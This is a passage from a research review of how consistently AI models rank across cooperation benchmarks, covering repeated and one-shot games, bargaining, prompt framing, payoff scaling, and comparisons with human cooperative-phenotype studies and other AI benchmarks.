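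Llama 3.3 70B is similarly inconsistent. It cooperated only 19.9% of the time in Affonso's games, but it contributed more than any other model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, and both players cooperated in 84% of Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas between Llama models. Its low score in Affonso's games therefore doesn't reflect a general tendency not to cooperate.

Gaps like these are better evidence against a single strong disposition than the correlations are. They show that the test can matter more than the model, but not how often this happens. Choosing the most striking examples from many tables exaggerates the disagreement.

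### Costless helping and general capability

If suites do agree, general capability is a possible cause. Yadav and colleagues tested directly whether capability and cooperation go together in their information-sharing game. Helping neither lowers nor raises an agent's own payoff, which comes only from the tasks it hands in. Each of the ten agents always has two tasks, and every task requires four pieces of information. An agent can collect the missing pieces in one round and hand in the task in the next, so perfect play over 20 rounds completes about 200 tasks (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A program that always asks, shares and submits completed 204.

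Yadav and colleagues measured capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Across eight models, rho between these ratings and the number of completed tasks was 0.08. With so few models, the plausible values run from about −0.7 to 0.7, so the result rules out a very close relationship but doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

Yadav and colleagues highlight o3, which completed 17% of the possible tasks, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. The two models perform nearly the same when software either makes or answers the requests, so this gap doesn't mean that o3-mini was three times as willing to help.

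o3 and o3-mini differ in the ordinary game, where an agent has to both answer requests and hand in tasks. o3 answered 60% of requests, compared with 95% for o3-mini. It also handed in only 45% of the tasks for which it already had all the information, while o3-mini handed in 95%. Handing in a task benefits both the agent and the group, so neither selfishness nor rivalry explains why o3 left so many unfinished. Part of its low score must come from poor execution, so comparing total output overstates the difference in willingness to cooperate.

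Total output depends on both willingness and skill. Across the eight models, it has a rho of 0.57 with the willingness score and 0.24 with the skill score. If greater capability raised skill but lowered willingness, the two effects could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero between capability and total output. With only eight models, the data fit this explanation about as well as they fit capability having no effect.

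### Capability in bargaining

In bargaining, capability makes a clearer difference. Liang and Xu tested three tiers of model from each company. They report that capability accounted for about 66% of the variation in efficiency that their supply-chain design produced. The weakest tier agreed to a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagship models.

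Part of the flagships' advantage came from longer bargaining. They took an average of 3.25 rounds to finish, compared with 2.75 for the weakest models. Liang and Xu suggest that capable models keep proposing and rejecting until they find a better contract, while weaker ones settle for an early offer. The efficiency figures don't penalize delay, and the flagships' lead would probably be smaller if they did.

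The company that made a model was a better predictor of who got the larger share than the model's capability. Capability did help among OpenAI's models, where replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2% against the same seller. The study therefore gives more reason to expect agreement among suites that measure joint gain than among suites that measure who concedes.

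*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) also found that models with higher scores on standard capability benchmarks generally did better in a buying and selling game, with some exceptions. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are now old. Its measures included sale prices and win rates, so the results suggest that capability can help models claim value as well as create it.

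Zhu and colleagues recorded how accurately models calculated the payoffs of multi-issue deals, which allows a rough check on one part of capability, arithmetic. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, the three models that created significantly more value than the business students, were at least 93% accurate. GPT-4.1 was right only 5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, and both created less value than the students. But good arithmetic wasn't enough to produce a high joint gain, since o4-mini was 96% accurate and still ranked second to last on that measure.

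The three models in both *PieArena* and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* are GPT-5, Grok 4.1 Fast and o4-mini. They rank in that order on joint gain, share taken and how long the common pool survived with a king. If a disposition to share more and bargain more softly made pools last longer, the models whose pools survived longest should have taken the smallest shares. General capability could produce the same order on all three measures. But three models could easily rank the same by chance, and Grok 4.1 Fast and o4-mini swap places when the king can lie.

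Weaker models may also score poorly because they don't follow the task. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* describes this problem in persuasion research, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models' advantage mostly disappeared after accounting for basics such as staying on topic. Similarly, two cooperation suites could rank models alike simply because both give low scores to models that misread the rules. Understanding the rules is a kind of capability, but it has little to do with how a competent model treats others.

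### Do larger models cooperate more?

Comparing models of different sizes within the same series removes many of the differences between companies and generations. The largest such comparison is *LLMs play prisoner’s Dilemma*, a short online report on more than 100 models that played about 10,000 repeated games against one another. Within a series, larger models defected less. Defection wasn't a reliable way to win, since the correlation between defection rate and win rate was below 0.5. GLM-4.5 reached the top 15 while cooperating often, partly by persuading opponents to accept a draw.

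Affonso's cooperation rates mostly show the same direction:

| Series | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (Nano, Mini, full) | 15.1% | 38.5% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 (Nano, Mini) | 1.5% | | 6.3% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 39.8% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 56.8% | | 56.2% |

The full-size GPT-4.1 and the two larger Claude models played only against scripted opponents, which exaggerates their lead. But the larger model also leads when both faced the same kinds of opponent, as GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano did, and GPT-5 Mini and Nano. The rate of cooperation after an opponent has cooperated, which depends less on the choice of opponents, also rises with size in the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude series. For GPT-4.1, it rises from 35.0% for Nano to 62.9% for Mini and 72.2% for the full-size model.

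Other suites show different effects, partly because they measure capability in different ways:

| Study | What distinguishes the more capable models | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs play prisoner’s Dilemma* | Size within a series | Defect less |
| Affonso, repeated games | Size within a series | Usually cooperate more |
| Rehm, fishery with laws | Size within a series | Much more efficient in the Claude pair, about equal for Qwen and GPT-5.4 |
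| Liang and Xu, bargaining | Tier within a company | Create more joint gain |
| Tewolde and colleagues, single games | Size, across companies | No difference, since recent models of all sizes defect |
| Yadav and colleagues, costless helping | Chatbot Arena rating | No clear difference |
| Li and Shirado, single games | Reasoning | Give less |

More capable models tend to do better when cooperating benefits them, as in repeated games, simulated fisheries and negotiations. This advantage disappears or reverses in games played only once and in tasks where helping costs the helper nothing but also gains it nothing. This pattern would be expected if greater capability mainly improves strategy and skill, without making models more willing to sacrifice anything. Rankings would then agree among the suites that reward strategy and skill.

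Results from the last round of Affonso's games partly support this explanation. GPT-4.1, the largest and most cooperative model in its series, almost never cooperated in that round, but Claude Opus 4.5 still cooperated more than half the time.

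## Experiments that change the test and keep the model

When separately published benchmarks rank models differently, the cause is rarely obvious because the benchmarks differ in so many ways. Controlled experiments are easier to interpret because researchers run the same models through the same game and change one thing, such as the size of the payoffs or the language of the prompt. If one small change reorders the models, there is little reason to expect benchmarks built by different teams to rank them the same way.

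Models can change their behavior without changing rank. Suppose three models cooperate 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. If new wording adds 20 points to each rate, this shared shift leaves the order the same. If the wording instead takes 30 points from the first model and adds 30 to the last, the rates become 40%, 50% and 60%. This crossover reverses the order, but it can't be seen in the average, which is still 50%. The planning step in *PieArena* produced mostly a shared shift, while *CoopEval*'s mechanisms changed the order more, though noise may explain much of that.

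### Multiplying the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number doesn't change the best move against any opponent, so game theory predicts no change in behavior. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using five models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and states the payoffs as penalties. In each round, two cooperators get a penalty of 2 each and two defectors get 6 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and the exploited partner gets 10. Each model played copies of itself at ten scales, from a hundredth of these penalties to a thousand times as much, with 200 games at each scale.

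Cooperation changed with the scale in every model. The range between a model's highest and lowest rates was 8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64 points for Grok 4.20. These are the rates at the smallest scale and at the original one:

| Model | Penalties × 0.01 | Rank | Penalties × 1 | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 1 | 77.4% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 2 | 41.6% | 5 | 9 |
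| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 3 | 57.6% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 4 | 45.2% | 4 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 5 | 80.9% | 1 | 16 |

The squared rank differences add up to 26, so rho = 1 − (6 × 26) / (5 × 24) = −0.30. Grok ranked as the least cooperative of the five models when the penalties were written as 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, and as the most cooperative when they were written as 2, 6 and 10.

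Han and colleagues also correlated the models' response curves (each model's ten cooperation rates in order of scale). The correlation averaged −0.10 across the ten pairs of models and was negative for six, so the models did not share a common response to scale. When one model cooperates more at a certain scale and another cooperates less, the gap between them changes and their ranking may reverse.

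Whether the order reverses depends on how large the gap was. The curves for GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 have a strong negative correlation (−0.72) and start close together, so the two models change places. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini also have a negative correlation, but Gemini leads by at least 26 points at every scale. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a stable order. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok both cooperate more as the penalties grow (0.85), but Grok's rate rises so much more that it overtakes GPT-5.4 Nano's.

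The rankings also change most at the smallest payoff scales. The five models rank in the same order at all four scales from 1 to 10. The average rho between rankings is 0.85 among the eight scales from 0.25 to 1,000, compared with 0.61 among all ten. Most suites use payoffs in ordinary whole numbers, so differences in scale alone would probably not change the models' order much.

Grok's opening move varied by 76 points across the scales, so most of its response to scale can't come from how a game develops. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how models process decimals and an exaggerated version of people's reactions to high stakes, but their experiment can't tell them apart.

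### Changing the language

An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), put more emphasis on language. It extended FAIRGAME, a program for running games between AI models, to a three-player public goods game. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played it in English and Vietnamese. When the prompt described the players as cooperative, the gap between languages reached 29 points. The gap was widest for GPT-4o and almost absent for Mistral, so a model's lead over Mistral could depend on the language.

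Huynh and colleagues concluded from a second set of games, in the prisoner's dilemma, that language had a stronger effect than the choice of model. Their evidence is weak because they name Arabic as the language with the most unconditional defection in the main text but English in the appendix.

Han and colleagues' later data contradict the claim. Their five models played in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, which together with the ten scales gives 250 average cooperation rates. An analysis of variance divides the differences among these rates by source:

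| Source of the differences | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which model is playing | 45.4% |
| Scale, same effect on all models | 5.8% |
| Language, same effect on all models | 1.5% |
| Combinations of language and scale, same effect on all models | 3.6% |
| Scale, different effect on each model | 17.9% |
| Language, different effect on each model | 17.0% |
| Remainder | 8.7% |

The choice of model has the largest effect. But effects that differ by model, which can change the ranking, add up to 35%, compared with about 11% for shifts shared by all the models. Changing the language has almost no effect on the models as a group, though it affects individual models considerably.

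These figures also give a rough idea of how well two suites could agree. Suppose two teams run the same models in this game, with the same rules, story and opponents, and each picks one language and one scale at random. After adjusting for the number of models, languages and scales, the expected correlation between their cooperation rates is about 0.44. If each team instead averaged over five languages and ten scales, it would be about 0.87. Both estimates are based on only five models.

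Part of the language effect comes from a flaw in the Chinese and Arabic prompts, which list penalties but instruct the model to maximize its reward. At the original scale, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86% of the time in English and 49% in Chinese, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 44% in English to 69% in Chinese. Rho is 0.20 between the English and Chinese rankings, compared with 0.80 between English and Vietnamese, whose prompts both have the correct goal.

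### Assigning a personality

Each player in Han and colleagues' games also got one line about its personality, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish." Averaged over all languages and scales, the results were:

| Model | Told it is cooperative | Told it is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 60% | 61% |
| Grok 4.20 | 55% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 35% |
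| Qwen3 235B | 7% | 80% |

Rho between the two columns is −0.10. Qwen moved from last place to second by cooperating far more when the prompt called it selfish. The likely reason is the interrogation story, in which a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Grok read the word this way, so both models may have followed the instruction but been scored as if they had done the opposite.

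The effect of the personality line also depends on the scale. When no penalty was greater than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini instead cooperated more if the prompt called them cooperative.

In Huynh and colleagues' public goods game, the word "selfish" was less ambiguous and the models reacted alike. When told that they were selfish, all three contributed between 0% and 2% of the time. These rates are too close to zero to rank the models. The prompt had also told them to maximize their own payoff.

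Even the layout of a personality description can matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave models the same strategic personality as plain text, as a longer description or as a table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing a ten-round prisoner's dilemma cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one. The table shows the largest difference that each kind of change made to cooperation, in percentage points:

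| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the personality | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Story around the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the game's history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Such uneven effects are likely to change how the models rank. If DeepSeek's cooperation rate were anywhere between about 31% and 90%, DeepSeek would rank below GPT-5.2 with the plain description and above it with the longer one.

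Self-play exaggerates the problem. Switching between the plain and descriptive versions changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents and by 75 points against its own copy. In self-play, a model that becomes a little less cooperative also faces a less cooperative partner, and each defection can provoke another. Claude and Gemini also changed more in self-play, but DeepSeek changed less. Two benchmark suites could therefore find different gaps between models with the same prompt because one uses self-play and the other uses scripted opponents.

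### Adding moral stakes

Moral framing greatly changes how much models cooperate but leaves their ranking nearly unchanged. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoralSim, which places the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in three business settings. In the first, partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them, but each can keep more by underreporting. In the second, companies can gain by violating users' privacy, and in the third, by selling a harmful cleaning product as safe. Each game also has a neutral version with no moral content.

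The opponent was a script that always cooperated or always defected. In half of the runs, a player whose payoff fell below a threshold went out of business. The table gives average cooperation over all these conditions:

| Model | Neutral | Moral stakes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
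| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more when there were moral stakes, by 25 points on average. The increases ranged from 8 to 48 points, but the models that gained most were mostly near the top already. The rank correlation (rho) between scores with and without moral stakes is 0.91, which is statistically significant for nine models. If suites differed only in how moral their stories sounded, their rankings would probably agree well.

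Every model also cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when it risked going out of business. Backmann and colleagues estimated the importance of each feature of the situation by scrambling it and measuring how much less accurately they could then predict a model's cooperation. For the four models they highlight, the type of game accounted for 26% to 53% of the total importance, and the risk of going out of business for at most 14%.

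Backmann and colleagues made a separate calculation for each model, so the choice of model was not among the features they compared. Their results therefore don't show that the type of game matters more than the model. The model seems to matter a great deal, since average cooperation under moral stakes ranged from 8% to 76% across models.

When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of their prompts three times each, cooperation by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by an average of only 1.8 points. Changing a prompt's theme can have more effect, at least in other kinds of game. *MEMO* (2026) described a simple form of poker in five prompts with the same rules but different themes, such as gladiators and spies, and found that the rankings changed substantially from one prompt to another.

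### Telling models that they are alike

Information about the partner can change the ranking of models that otherwise behave the same. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma after reading a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was to them. Without a score, eight of the nine defected essentially every time, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

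The score separated the eight defectors into three groups:

- **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B** went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. All six had reached full cooperation by a score of 80%.
- **GPT-5.4 mini** defected at every level.
- **Claude Haiku 4.5** cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

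GPT-4o was the most cooperative model when the prompt didn't mention similarity, but it ranked seventh when the prompt gave a similarity score of 100%. A suite that used only the game without similarity scores would not show the large difference between GPT-5.4 mini and the six models that came to cooperate fully.

The six models may have cooperated more because they expected a similar partner to make the same choice, not because they had become kinder. Suppose that two defectors earn 1 point each, two cooperators earn 2 each, and a player who cooperates alone earns 0. If a player switches from defecting to cooperating, and the partner does the same with probability b, switching earns 2b on average, which is more than 1 when b exceeds one half. Kundu and colleagues found this kind of reasoning in up to 96% of the models' written explanations when similarity was high, while concern for the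 total payoff was mostly absent. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the partner's choice as independent of its own, in which case defecting always earns more. The test therefore mostly measures how a model reasons about correlated decisions. A suite that pairs a model with copies of itself, and tells it so, might unintentionally measure the same thing.

### Trust that depends on the partner

The experiments so far compare models whose dispositions are unknown. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) instead trained different expectations into copies of the same model, Qwen3-32B. One copy was trained on thousands of invented documents in which people mostly use AI assistants to help others, and another on matching documents in which people mostly use them to exploit others. The copies then played a trust game, choosing how much of $10 to send to a partner after reading a record of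 the partner's ten past exchanges.

| Partner's record | Who decides what to return | Copy trained on helpful users | Copy trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | A person | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| Generous | A user of AI assistants | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Generous | A random device | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Exploitative | A person | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Exploitative | A random device | $5.4 | $7.2 |

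When the partner was human, the copy trained on exploitative users sent less than the other copy. When a random device decided the return, the difference disappeared or reversed. A trust benchmark that used random devices as partners would therefore rank this copy equal to or above the other, even though the researchers had trained it to be distrustful.

The reversal may be specific to Qwen. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, OLMo. Its distrustful copy again sent more to an exploitative device than to a person with the same record ($3.5 against $1.5), but its trusting copy still sent the device more than the distrustful copy did ($6.5).

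The trained difference also carried over to a simulation of a shared resource. When one distrustful copy joined four ordinary agents, none of the 15 groups kept the resource going for twelve months. When a trusting copy joined instead, 14 of 15 did. So a single trained difference can affect behavior in both a trust game and a commons game, as a general disposition would have to. This doesn't show that the differences between released models come from a single cause.

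### Can a disposition depend on context?

Crossovers don't rule out real dispositions. A person who lends money to friends but never to strangers is consistent, even though a test with friends and a test with strangers would give opposite scores. A model could have a stable rule such as "cooperate with partners who reason as I do." That rule would produce different cooperation rates in different tests, and two models with different rules could swap ranks from one test to another. The important questions are whether each model's behavior varies with context in a repeatable way and whether that pattern predicts its behavior in a new test.

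Some of the evidence supports this reply. Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs, the wording and the benchmark that supposedly produced the similarity score, and several models still responded in much the same way. Backmann and colleagues' paraphrases barely changed how GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 behaved. In MoralSim, the features of the situation explained 87% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1's cooperation, so its behavior changed with the context but was highly predictable.

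Other models' behavior is harder to describe by a rule. The same features explained only 26% of the variation for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to cooperate with a partner whose similarity score was 100%. When the prompt named a benchmark as the source of the score, the refusal went away and the model's cooperation rose steadily with similarity.

Repeatable behavior isn't enough to show a disposition, either. In Han and colleagues' data, Grok cooperated 88% of the time when the penalties were multiplied by 10, 65% at 100, and 87% at 1,000. The dip appears in all five languages, so it is unlikely to be noise. But it doesn't seem to be part of Grok's character, and it doesn't help predict how Grok would behave in a negotiation or a fishery. Behavior that changes with context is evidence of a disposition only if the changes depend on something relevant to cooperation, such as who the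 partner is or what the partner has done.

Existing rankings could disagree even if every model followed sensible and stable rules. A suite that uses one kind of partner, one scale and one prompt tests models under a single set of conditions, and the same rules may put the models in a different order under another suite's conditions. To test directly whether models follow stable rules, a researcher would have to measure how each model responds to several partners and framings in one suite, use the results to predict its scores in another, and check whether those predictions are better than assuming that the order stays the same.

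## The same question asked of people and of other AI benchmarks

A correlation of 0.3 between two cooperation tests is low only if similar tests usually correlate more strongly. Economists and psychologists have had the same people play several cooperation games, and AI researchers have compared benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as reasoning or bias. Their results show roughly how much agreement is normal.

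### The "cooperative phenotype"

For *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (2014), Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand collected game decisions from more than 1,400 people. In one comparison, 576 people played a dictator game, a public goods game and both roles of a trust game, once each. Those who gave more in one game tended to give more in the others. Decisions made an average of 124 days apart were correlated about as strongly.

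The same people also played games in which they could pay to punish others. A factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain many correlations, put the cooperative decisions on one factor and the punishments on another. Peysakhovich and colleagues concluded that people have a general inclination to benefit others at their own expense, which they called the cooperative phenotype. They added that the games aren't interchangeable, because some also depend on what a player expects of others or on a preference for reciprocity or equality.

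Later studies found much the same structure. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* (2017) analyzed 12 measures. Contributions to public goods, restraint in a commons game, trust, offers in ultimatum games and donations to charity all had loadings (roughly, correlations) above 0.4 on a cooperation factor and close to zero on a punishment factor. Punishments and rejected ultimatum offers showed the reverse pattern. *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* (2021) found the same two groups of behavior. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög's *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (2017) found positive correlations between games among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. A replication, *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* (2023), added coordination games and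 larger stakes, and again found one factor for cooperation and one for punishment.

DeepSeek R1 never contributed in Li and Shirado's public goods game but always punished selfishness toward a third party. If cooperation and punishment are separate traits in AI models, as they seem to be in people, this combination isn't evidence against a general cooperative disposition.

### How strongly one game predicts another

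*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) reports every correlation between the decisions of 61 people in four games. One was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player could respond to the first player's move. Another was a modified dictator game, in which people chose either to keep £20 and leave the other player with nothing, or to have both players receive the same smaller amount. The lower the equal amount they would accept, the more money they were willing to give up for equality.

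| | Minimum ultimatum offer accepted | Paying for equality | Ultimatum offer | Public goods contribution | Cooperating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paying for equality** | −0.03 | | | | |
| **Ultimatum offer** | 0.40 | 0.13 | | | |
| **Public goods contribution** | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | | |
| **Cooperating first** | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.24 | |
| **Returning cooperation** | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

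The 15 correlations average 0.21. Returning cooperation, the second player's response to a cooperative first move, correlates at 0.37 on average with the other decisions, while the correlations among those other decisions average only 0.13. How reliably a model returned cooperation also determined almost the whole ranking in Affonso's battery.

Nine of the 61 people were cooperative in all four decisions: they offered an even split, cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed at least half of their money to the public good. If these decisions had been unrelated, at most about four people would have done this. Eleven others did none of these things.

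Weak correlations between single decisions can still add up to a measurable trait, because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each decision. If k decisions have an average correlation of r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected correlation between their average and the average of k other decisions of the same kind:

correlation between averages = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For six decisions with an average correlation of 0.21, the correlation between their average and the average of six more like them is 6 × 0.21 / (1 + 5 × 0.21) = 0.61. An average over six decisions therefore predicts another such average fairly well, even though one decision is a poor guide to the next. This is how Peysakhovich and colleagues could find a general trait while Blanco and colleagues emphasized how little carries over from game to game.

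*Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?* (Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues, 2013) had the same people play five games, several months apart so that one game would be less likely to influence the next. People's behavior was strongly consistent across the games, and those who cooperated also expected others to cooperate. *Cooperation in public goods games* (Mullett, McDonald and Brown, 2019) gave people two tasks with matching incentives, in which they responded to other players' moves. People's average level of conditional cooperation in one task predicted their level in the other, but 28% of responses clearly reversed a preference from the other task. Mullett and colleagues nevertheless describe prosociality as a trait of the individual, similar to risk aversion.

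The average correlations for AI models are in the same range:

| Source | What was compared | Cases | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanco and colleagues | Six decisions in four games | 61 people | 0.21 |
| Cobben and colleagues | Five kinds of game in high-stakes stories | 15 models | 0.25 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Four games, all repeated | 6 models | 0.33 |
| *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* | Manipulation in six environments | 6 models | 0.06 |

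By this measure, models aren't obviously less consistent than people. But Blanco and colleagues' participants made most of their decisions only once, so noise probably lowered their correlations a good deal. If each decision had a reliability of 0.5, the participants' true average correlation would be about 0.42. Cobben and colleagues tested each model on 1,535 stories, so noise can't have lowered the models' average nearly as much. Two of their five games mainly test whether players can match each other's choices. Among the other three, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, the average correlation is 0.37.

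### Correct averages, wrong individuals

Blanco and colleagues tested inequality aversion, the theory that people dislike earning less than others ("envy") or more than others ("guilt"). They estimated each person's envy from the ultimatum game and guilt from the modified dictator game, then used these estimates to predict behavior in the other games.

The theory often predicted how the group would behave but not which individuals would behave that way. For the first move of the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted that the 30 people with the least envy would cooperate. The number who cooperated was 21, which is not significantly different from 30. But only 10 of the 30 predicted cooperators cooperated, compared with 11 of the 31 predicted defectors. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the theory captures different motives in different games and that these motives are only weakly correlated within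 a person.

The same could easily happen with AI models. A study might show that models' average cooperation rate matches a theory's prediction in both a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, even though different models cooperate in each game.

### From games to behavior outside the laboratory

Games that agree with each other may not predict behavior outside the games. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested this with 363 people who came to a laboratory in London on three days. They filled in a questionnaire about past good deeds on the first day, played seven games on the second, and did an unrelated task on the third. As they left on the third day, a research assistant asked each person to do one of five things: help carry boxes, lend a phone, or donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's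 own research.

Decisions were fairly consistent across the games. Of the 24 pairs of game decisions that could be compared, 16 were significantly correlated, three of them above 0.4. (The paper reports 32 of 48 and six because its table lists each pair twice.) People who rejected ultimatum offers tended to give more in the other games, so cooperation and punishment were less separate here than in the factor analyses.

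The games did not predict how people responded to the requests. Only one of 48 correlations was significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. The games were also only weakly related to past good deeds. Three of the eight game decisions had significant correlations with the questionnaire about those deeds, all below 0.2.

These results are weaker evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. Between 44 and 73 people faced each request, and a comparison with 50 people would detect a true correlation of 0.2 less than a third of the time. A single request is also a noisy measure of how helpful somebody is. For the request to carry boxes, 88% of people agreed, which left little variation to predict. *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour* (2022) found a relationship between 897 New Zealanders' choices in several games and their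 own reports of environmentally friendly behavior, though people may exaggerate such reports.

*On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), the journal version of the London study, added a meta-analysis of earlier research and still concluded that the games explain behavior in the field poorly. The earlier studies had mixed results. Most compared one game with one real-life behavior, and journals are more likely to publish such a comparison when it finds a correlation.

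The AI cooperation suites are all games or simulations as well. Even if models ranked in the same order on all of them, that order might not hold when the models negotiate or share resources on behalf of real users.

### Agreement among 56 AI benchmarks

The largest comparison of AI benchmarks by what they are meant to measure found strong agreement on capabilities and much less on safety. Meera Desai and colleagues ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They labelled each benchmark by what its creators said it measured. Seventeen fell under four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 under seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. They then calculated rank correlations for every pair of benchmarks to see whether those with the same label ranked the models more similarly.

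Desai and colleagues first removed eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. In four, the top scores were too close to those of mid-ranked models. The other four mainly measured whether a model gave its answer in the expected format. In one of these, models were told to reply with a single word, although 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north." On those questions, 47 of the 53 models scored zero.

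Rankings on benchmarks for the same capability agreed consistently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues also compared two statistical models of the individual answers on each pair of benchmarks. One gave each AI model a single ability score for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate score for each. On unseen answers, using separate scores raised the probability of correctly telling a right answer from a wrong one by an average of 0.012 for capability pairs and 0.032 for safety pairs. A single score was therefore nearly enough for two benchmarks of the same capability but worked less well for two of the same safety concept.

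However, reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as much as with one another, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities. Some safety benchmarks also seemed to measure capability. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John," but so might a model that reasons badly. Fishing simulations have a similar flaw, since they don't distinguish a model that overfishes out of greed from one that does so because of bad arithmetic.

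Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that the benchmarks are badly made. A concept such as bias may have several sides, and what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the setting. The same is probably true of cooperation. A prisoner's dilemma, a fishery and a salary negotiation could each be a good test of one side of cooperation, even if they ranked different models as the most cooperative.

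### The effect of score format

Desai and colleagues also found signs of method effects. Among the bias benchmarks, scores for gender and race within one benchmark were more similar than scores for gender in two different benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues used the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to estimate how much a shared concept label and a shared score format each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free text that has to match a reference answer, and free text that another language model judges. Format predicted agreement better, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for the concept label. When they distinguished only between model-judged benchmarks and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept label disappeared.

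These numbers probably overstate the effect of format, because the judged and unjudged benchmarks also mostly measure different things. All the judged benchmarks measure refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a judge. The reasoning and comprehension benchmarks would agree with one another in any format, since both abilities depend on general capability. The best evidence for an effect of format is the one refusal benchmark that uses multiple choice. Its ranking was closer to those of the other multiple-choice tests than to those of the other refusal tests, but it is only one benchmark.

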